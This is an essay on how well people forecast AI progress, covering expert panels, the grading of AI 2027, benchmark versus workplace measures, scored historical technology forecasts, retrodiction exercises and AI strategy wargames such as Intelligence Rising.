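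The panel's early forecasts of AI capability already look too low. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to have essentially solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is on the panel. He also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

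Nine months after the first survey, the panel again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

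The same people raised their expectations, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs more. Nobody can score those ratings before 2040. But a new model nearly reached both groups' end-of-2026 forecasts for METR's time horizon before the same survey closed, so both groups had apparently been right to raise their expectations but hadn't raised them enough.

The panel has also shown how easily people can misread a forecast. The institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario of AI progress matched reality best. It first reported their answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was 99% sure that 23% would choose that scenario would have given the same answer as one who was 51% sure. Readers noticed the mistake and the institute corrected its report. Without the correction, forecasters might have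 compared the eventual result with a probability the experts never gave.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions about how AI would develop over the following years. Its critics thought the predicted pace was much too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, or about 18 months for each year of the scenario.

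The grade depends a lot on how one calculates it. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66%, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104% as fast as one trajectory from the group's model and 66% as fast as the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error. The scenario overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score for mid-2025 (85% expected, 74.5% reached) but underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue ($18 billion expected, about $20 billion reached).

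The grade rose as more results arrived. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

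All the forecasters in the group now expect AI to be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027. They had compared their predictions with results twice in the previous ten months, and both times progress had seemed slower than in the scenario, so that feedback gave them no reason to expect a speed-up. They were also reacting to an estimate rather than an outcome, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

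### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them when forecasters began predicting whether AI would solve another. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI system to solve one independently and have its proof published. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

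Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems. He released it on November 20, 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Todd's review, written a month earlier, lists another AI solution to a Millennium problem, which OpenAI published in September.

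Even forecasts made a few months ahead were far too low. The writer Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Wilson found that AI forecasting systems now roughly match professional forecasters on general questions, but they evidently had the same trouble as people in predicting AI progress.

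The expert panel's members will get much less useful feedback from their own question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and 20% by 2030. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule and cut his estimate for 2027 to 2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

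The 2027 question will therefore resolve "no", even though the proof arrived in 2026. A forecaster who said 10% will score 0.01 and Mayland will score 0.0004, so anyone who looks only at the scores would conclude that 10% was too high. The 2030 question could also resolve "no", since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems that mathematicians had already solved.

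In this case, forecasters can learn more by checking their reasons than by waiting for their scores. Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities argued that these problems need new concepts and that current AI can only apply known techniques. Others pointed out that the Clay Institute would take years to accept a proof. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the first argument but doesn't affect the second, yet forecasters who relied on either argument may get the same score for 2027.

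### Who improved

Todd gives the clearest account of a forecaster correcting his mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that the best scores at the end of 2026 would be 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. By the end of 2025 they had already reached 40% and 53%. Most other panellists' forecasts for both benchmarks were even lower than his.

He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points when he should have used odds. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because the odds of a right answer roughly double in both cases. If the odds double at each step, a model that starts at 2% gets about 4% after one step and 72% after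 seven. A forecaster who saw the first step and added two points each time would expect only 16% after seven steps.

Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. His best example is METR's time horizon at 80% success, for which he predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and most people predicted about three. But he scored only a handful of questions, and he now thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may be too high. He could have corrected the mistake about units without feedback, by plotting past scores.

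The researcher Ajeya Cotra has published two consecutive rounds of forecasts, so she is one of the few people whose progress others can check. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she scored the answers she gave to the AI Digest survey in December 2024. She placed third among the 421 respondents, but her forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion and was actually about $30.5 billion.

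In January 2026 Cotra predicted that METR's record time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains her reasoning. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher because progress might have sped up. Doubling every four months would have brought the horizon to about 39 hours. In February METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March she expected the year to end with a record above 100 hours.

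She had given little weight to the faster trend, as Todd had done the year before. Her results for 2025 suggested lowering her benchmark forecasts, which would have made her miss by more. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, was also too low. She extended the recent trend and predicted 169 for the end of 2026, but the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174.

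Her revenue forecasts may have improved. For the end of 2026, she forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her forecast will probably be too low again, though perhaps by a smaller factor.

Todd, Cotra, the *AI 2027* group and the panel all noticed that they had been wrong and changed their forecasts within months. Forecasters in 2021 had less opportunity to learn from their errors in this way. But nobody has yet shown that feedback made a group of AI forecasters more accurate.

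### Other explanations for better scores

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was much closer to the truth than the benchmark forecasts in the persuasion tournament. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the better result doesn't show that forecasters learned between 2022 and 2024. AI Digest found its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so it reached people who already followed AI closely and expected rapid progress. They might also have done better than the tournament's forecasters in 2022.

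Errors also have less time to build up in one-year forecasts than in three-year ones. Revenue in 2025 was 1.9 times the median forecast. If forecasters underestimated growth by the same factor for three years in a row, revenue would be 1.9³, or about 6.9, times their forecast. A forecaster who moves from three-year to one-year questions will therefore look much more accurate without having learned anything.

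Surprises about AI tend to share causes, so the dozens of resolved questions provide far fewer independent lessons. Alexander notes that some forecasting experts doubt that AI poses a special problem for forecasters. They could be right, because one unexpected acceleration can make many sensible forecasts too low at once. But forecasts have been too low in several separate periods since 2021, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

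The acceleration also makes people who always expect fast progress look like good forecasters. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. These leaders benefit from optimism, so they would probably have made similar predictions if progress had been slow. Some of their predictions were badly wrong. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

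Researchers could test whether practice helps by repeatedly scoring the same people's one-year forecasts on similar questions and comparing them with newcomers' forecasts and a trend line. The expert panel, which plans to run until 2028, could do this for some of its questions. The test would be most informative if progress slowed, because it would then distinguish people who had learned to judge the evidence from those who had only learned to guess high.

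### Whether benchmarks overstate ability at real work

A forecaster could become very good at predicting benchmarks and still be wrong about what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the most influential forecasts have this problem. He compared estimates of METR's time horizon at 80% success, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with figures OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies.

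For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The trajectory in *AI 2027* gave a horizon more than 110 times as long as either internal figure. For the best models on September 1, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own work. Naam also found that the gap had grown between June and October.

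He thinks much of this comes from how people build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to score the answers, so designers choose tidy tasks with a clear definition of success and leave out the messiness of real work. He does not blame the forecasters, who had little real-world data until recently, and he calls some of their predictions stunningly accurate.

Naam's critics reply that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison. It requires an extra conversion, and METR's own measurements of the newest models are very uncertain because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge them. Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This is hard to rule out because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. But it can't be the main explanation, because Anthropic would need an enormous lead to account for a 33-fold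 gap in results for OpenAI's own models.

The critics also suggest that some of the companies' internal tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks could not be done by anyone, perhaps because the request was based on a mistake, an AI system would need to succeed on 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect system could not reach 80%, and its measured time horizon would be close to zero.

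Evidence from actual use is mixed on whether AI can handle long tasks. Cotra describes AI agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, but these tasks came with very precise specifications. Customers are paying far more for AI than almost anyone expected, which suggests that they find it useful. But they might be paying for huge numbers of short tasks, so the revenue doesn't show that AI can handle long ones.

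Naam's figures weaken the argument that someone who predicts METR's time horizon well should be trusted on when AI will replace human researchers, though they don't affect the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts themselves. Forecasters would learn more about forecasting that replacement if they also practised on the internal measures that OpenAI and Google have started to publish.

### Forecasting AI's effects on society

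Benchmark forecasters have learned to plot the trend in the right units and take a recent acceleration seriously. A similar rule is much harder to find for AI's effects on society, because forecasters have missed in both directions. In the AI Digest survey, they expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. According to Todd, most people on the expert panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, but a forecast of no change would have been as accurate.

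Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a longer record than most forecasters. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up. He expected chatbots that wrote notes to themselves as they reasoned, then AI agents, and by 2023 enough revenue to pay for training runs costing $100 million. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. He expected a large surge in AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet divided along ideological lines.

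*AI 2027* shows a similar pattern so far. Its technical predictions are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Four years of experience and a team of forecasters do not seem to have made the political predictions much better, although one failed prediction is weak evidence. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record of predicting capabilities will matter less than it used to.

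Epoch AI suspects that the survey's respondents did worse at forecasting real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Better measurements would help, but forecasters would still have to guess how voters, companies and governments will react to systems that do not exist yet.

Some social questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to practice on. Self-driving vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the expert panel's median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland, the superforecaster who read the Clay Institute's rules, assumed the share would double each year and forecast 2.2%. He thought city-by-city regulation would hold the vehicles back even if the technology was ready. The result will show whose estimate was closer. A forecaster who has written down how many cities she expects to allow the vehicles can also see whether she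 misjudged regulation or the technology.

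## Practising on past technologies

AI forecasters have to wait for new results, but the results for older technologies are already known. Researchers score forecasts made decades ago to see how accurate such forecasts tend to be. In the main scoring studies, hit rates for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from the grading rules. Researchers can also practise retrodiction, which means forecasting a past change using only evidence available at the time and then checking the answer. Retrodiction gives much faster feedback, but there is hardly any evidence that it makes people better at forecasting new technologies.

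### Four scorings of old forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts graded the list. They used five grades, from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). They gave some of their best marks to the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation lasting months and to mining with nuclear explosives.

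*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scores forecasts that named a year for some event. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel, and reports the grades that ten senior US Army scientists gave them. Arb Research, a consultancy, graded the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and Karnofsky reports the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

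| Scoring | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts that named a year | 1 to 10 | Event came within 30% of the forecast period, either side of the named year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | The same | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20 to 30 | Technology existed in working form by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
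| Arb Research: Asimov | 52 | 30 or more | Clearly right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 44% |
| Arb Research: Clarke | 277 | 30 or more | The same | 47% |
| Arb Research: Heinlein | 60 | 30 or more | The same | 32% |

Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on the grading rule. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and a company was already selling it in 2005. Kott and Perconti's graders would call the forecast right, because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would call it wrong, because the forecast period was 25 years, so the drone had to appear within 7.5 years of 2020, and it appeared 15 years early.

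Kott and Perconti were generous in other ways. They dropped statements that were too vague to grade and gave credit for any technology in experimental use in a developed country. Their list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. Two of the sources predicted aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. An average over the list is therefore a poor guide to any one forecaster's reliability. The graders also did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted, which Kott and Perconti call a far more profound limitation than the vague wording.

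Although the scoring rules differed, three of the studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's, forecasts averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its capability was rising and its cost falling steadily, and people could already see these trends in 1967. This is encouraging for anyone who forecasts AI by extending trends in computing power.

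Accuracy seems to fall as the horizon lengthens. Fye and colleagues allowed a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine, yet the longer forecasts still did much worse. Karnofsky describes a similar decline in the predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Graders found that his predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but for 2019 the wrong ones outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one.

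### Is a 45% hit rate any good?

Karnofsky considers this record "fine". He chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because they were known for accurate predictions, and he thinks they were mostly making casual guesses. Asimov still made some impressive predictions in 1964 about the year 2014, including that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky argues that today's forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust because the forecasters spend far longer on the evidence and have often trained their calibration.

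His hit rates leave out the predictions that Arb's graders marked as ambiguous or near misses. If we count those as failures, Asimov drops from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, which makes them hard to get wrong, and Arb usually filled in the author's average time horizon. Heinlein also made opposite predictions about the common cold, so one of them was bound to come true. He wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure, and in another that they would have conquered it.

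Extra work does not necessarily make a forecast more reliable. If a long report's answer depends mainly on one guessed number, such as how quickly computing will get cheaper, the answer is about as reliable as the guess.

Muehlhauser is more doubtful than Karnofsky about what anyone can learn from such records. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is clear enough to score. But a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be true or false, depending on what counts as reliable. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and they often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their forecasts.

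His most serious objection is that there is usually nothing to compare a hit rate with. Kahn and Wiener's 45% is unimpressive if well-informed people in 1967 would have expected most of the innovations that arrived, but remarkable if those innovations would have seemed far-fetched. Arb tried to deal with this by having graders estimate how difficult each prediction had been, but the graders already knew the outcomes.

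Kahn and Wiener were almost certainly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that gave these innovations a "great likelihood", and Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to arrive. If they had given each one a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

The forecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.25 if they had said 50% every time. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That seems true of some of them, especially on computing. But this modest claim gives little help to someone deciding between a 10% and a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

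Scoring old forecasts is also slow, which limits how much material anyone can practise on. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract and grade the predictions in one article by Asimov. The models matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb. The test was small and used models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

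### Early predictions about AI

Many early forecasts about AI did not do well, although forecasts about computing may have. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that the hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer did not beat the champion in a match until 40 years later. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back about 16 years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

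The most famous quotations make the period's forecasts look worse than they were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains clear errors. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs.

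The only expert survey from the period found more sober forecasts. In 1972, researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would match adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The largest group therefore expected it after 2022, which looks sensible today. A collection of only memorable quotations would leave out forecasts like these.

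Many researchers did learn from the failed predictions, a rare case of AI forecasters correcting themselves after a clear miss. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had embarrassed the field. But the lesson they took was to expect less, and forecasters who still followed it after 2021 would have underestimated recent progress even more.

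In a later study, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for AI and found that people most often placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which many people repeated as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of timing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the second finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The first finding does not depend on that division, but such collections can draw on a narrow set of people. In one that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists, or people whom a single interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

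Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, looked closely at five predictions. One was the criticism of early AI by Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher behind the five-stage model of skill. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment. Muehlhauser guessed that Dreyfus would have persuaded him at the time. He could not be confident because he already knew that the optimists had been wrong, a problem shared by anyone who practises on history.

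### A retrodiction, step by step

In a retrodiction exercise, somebody other than the learner should prepare the material, since the person who writes the question has to know the answer. An exercise about home computers in the United States might go like this:

1. *Choose a date.* The learner has to forecast from the start of 1995.
2. *Fix the evidence.* She sees Census Bureau figures for the share of households with a computer, which was about 8% in 1984, 15% in 1989 and 23% in 1993. She can also read newspapers and trade magazines up to the end of 1994, including stories about the new World Wide Web.
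3. *Set the question.* What is the chance that at least half of households will have a computer in 2000?
4. *Score the answer.* She writes down a probability and her reasons, then learns the result.

If she extends the recent trend of 2 percentage points a year, she gets 37% of households in 2000. She could instead extrapolate the odds, as Todd learned to do with benchmark scores. The odds grew from 0.18 to 0.30 in the four years to 1993, and at the same rate they would reach about 0.75 by 2000, or 43% of households. Both estimates fall short of half, so she might give a 20% chance of reaching it.

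The Census Bureau's survey in August 2000 found computers in 51% of households, so the learner's 20% forecast has a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who said 50% because they thought the web would give people a new reason to buy a computer would have scored 0.25. The learner's notes show that she treated the computer as the same product throughout, and she can look for that mistake in her next case. She should not make too much of one result, because if the survey had found 49%, just below the 50% threshold, her forecast would have scored 0.04. A better exercise would ask for the chance of passing several levels, such as 35%, 50% and 65%.

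Sage, the organisation behind the AI Digest survey, built Pastcasting for this kind of practice. The tool uses resolved questions from forecasting sites. Users pick questions whose outcomes they don't know, search for information from before a set date, and see their score straight away. Clearer Thinking recommends its Retrocaster assessment to people who want to practise forecasting. A person can answer dozens of questions in a weekend with tools like these. But most questions on forecasting sites cover months or a few years, so they give little practice at judging how a technology will develop over decades.

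### Knowing how it turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how much knowing the outcome can distort such judgments. He had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. The table compares the average probabilities.

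| Outcome | People told nothing | People told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they believed had happened. Because the British won, a 34% forecast of a British victory has a Brier score of 0.44, while a 57% forecast has a better score of 0.18, so hindsight alone could make an ordinary forecaster look skilled. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained. Telling people to forget what happened is therefore not enough to prevent hindsight bias in a retrodiction exercise.

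Fischhoff could use an obscure war, but it is hard to find an obscure technology that changed the world. Most adults know that the web took off, and this may influence the learner in the computer exercise even if she has never seen the figure for 2000. Whoever prepares the exercise could disguise the case by calling the computer "product X" and showing only the numbers. But then the learner couldn't use what she knows about why people buy computers, and using that knowledge is part of the skill she is trying to build.

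Studying only famous transitions would teach a forecaster to overestimate how often promising technologies succeed. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 promising technologies transform an industry. If an exercise contains those 10 and only 2 of the failures, she will see a success rate of 83% instead of 10%. Weather services that train forecasters on archived storms have to include ordinary days for the same reason. Old lists of forecasts are a good source of cases because they were written before anyone knew which ideas would fail. Kahn and Wiener's list includes hibernation and nuclear excavation as well as business computers.

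The shortage of comparable cases is harder to fix. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions were on the scale of transformative AI, so a learner has two cases. She could get perhaps a few dozen by adding smaller changes such as electrification, railways and the internet, but many of these depended on one another, and the records get thinner the further back she goes. She could still learn useful general lessons from them, such as that a technology can take decades to spread after it first works, but she could not find out whether her 20% forecasts of a transformation come true 20% of the time.

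### Models that stop at a past date

A language model trained only on text from before a certain date can't have learned what happened afterwards, so it avoids the learner's main problem. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv, Manela and Wu built a series of models, each trained on text available by a particular time, and used them to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. The predictions were about as profitable as those of a much larger Llama model whose training data included text from after the events. The researchers concluded that training on later text had given the larger model only a modest advantage. That may not hold for the history of technology, since a model is far more likely to have learned that the internet succeeded than how share prices moved on a particular day.

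In December 2025 a team that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could ask the 1913 model how likely it was that most homes would have electricity by 1950, and repeat this for hundreds of other technologies. Researchers could use a model with a 1967 cutoff to estimate how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations seemed at the time, which would supply the comparison that Muehlhauser found missing.

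These models are small and reason poorly by current standards, because there is much less text from before 1913 than on today's internet. Misdated text, or an old book with a modern introduction, can also reveal later events to them. Ordinary models that look things up have a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that a search limited to old pages can still leak an outcome, because the search engine may rank those pages by what later turned out to matter.

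AI systems seem to benefit from practising on resolved questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on past questions from a prediction market and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. On questions outside its training set, the model matched or beat OpenAI's much more capable o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated. Most of those questions were short-range, so the result does not show that a model could learn to forecast technological change decades ahead.

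No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to practise on past technologies and then scored them on new questions about AI. Such a trial would need to include questions on which AI progress could disappoint, because participants might learn only the rule "bet on computers".

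## Simulations, tabletop exercises and wargames

Simulations let people practise responding to technological changes that have not yet happened, which they cannot do by studying past technologies. Players might take the roles of presidents and company heads, make decisions about an imagined AI crisis, and see within minutes what follows. This feedback is fast, but it comes from other players, a facilitator or a computer program. Weather simulators replay real storms, so trainees can compare their warnings with what the weather did, whereas an AI game has no real event to check against.

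The US military defines a wargame as a made-up conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that many people in the Department of Defense use the word for computer models of combat instead. A tabletop exercise is a similar game in which players mostly talk through a scenario.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about competition to develop advanced AI. A group of academics has been refining it since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version for eight players, with two running each of four organisations. The US and Chinese governments each have a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of AI research.

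Each turn represents one or two years:

1. *Negotiation.* Players make deals, for example to share data or work together on safety.
2. *Private actions.* They can spy on rivals or start secret research projects.
3. *Public actions.* A government might regulate AI products or break up a company.
4. *World update.* The facilitator announces what has changed, and the next turn begins.

Each organisation has limited AI "talent", which it can assign to research or products. Research unlocks more advanced technologies on a chart, and players roll one die for each unit of talent they put into a project. Suppose Alphabet's players promise the US president that they will slow down, then put three units into a secret project. If they roll well, they gain a technology that nobody else knows about. The facilitator also tracks "world chaos", a measure of how unstable the world has become.

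Players should mostly do what the real person they represent would do. But about one action in ten should be something they think has only a 10% chance of happening, so that the game also explores unlikely events. Games usually last four to eight turns. Afterwards the facilitator reveals any secrets, and players discuss what surprised them and record any disagreements with how the facilitator decided the results.

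In earlier versions, the facilitator decided almost everything. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had reportedly developed AGI, and sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe. These details give players something to react to, but they are not forecasts.

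### What happened in the games

By the end of 2019, Avin and colleagues had tested the game at more than 30 events. In almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous and the benefits of new ones were unclear. Players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to reach a good outcome. They found it easier to agree if they started early or saw a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion.

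*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Axios presented the project's results as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead developers to adopt unsafe technology.

The designers built some of this competition into the game by making talent scarce to create tension between players. The players could have agreed to stop, so their persistence is still some evidence about how people behave in such a position. But many of them knew little about what the head of an AI lab does, so they may have behaved quite differently from real lab heads.

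Most players told the organisers they would like to play again, and many wanted to read more about the subject. Rosen and Kerr (2024), in *Wargaming Preferences*, similarly found that students at the US Naval War College considered a wargame a valuable way to learn. People can enjoy a game and feel they have learned from it without making better decisions or forecasts afterwards.

Organisers have different aims, and a game can succeed at one while failing at the others:

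- *Rehearsing decisions.* The game should help players act better in a real crisis, even if that crisis is quite different from the one they played.
- *Finding overlooked possibilities.* The game should bring up something plausible that nobody had considered. One good discovery can justify the effort.
- *Improving probabilities.* Events in the game should happen about as often as they would in the world. This is the most demanding aim, and the one most relevant to forecasting.

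In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a game in Warsaw that mostly served the second aim. They tested how their campaigns would fare as AGI arrived, and found that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. They could use this finding to prepare for food shortages without knowing how likely shortages are.

### Predicting how real conflicts ended

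Experimental evidence suggests that role-play can improve forecasts of what people in a conflict will decide. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, used disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts. One was a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Participants had to choose whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

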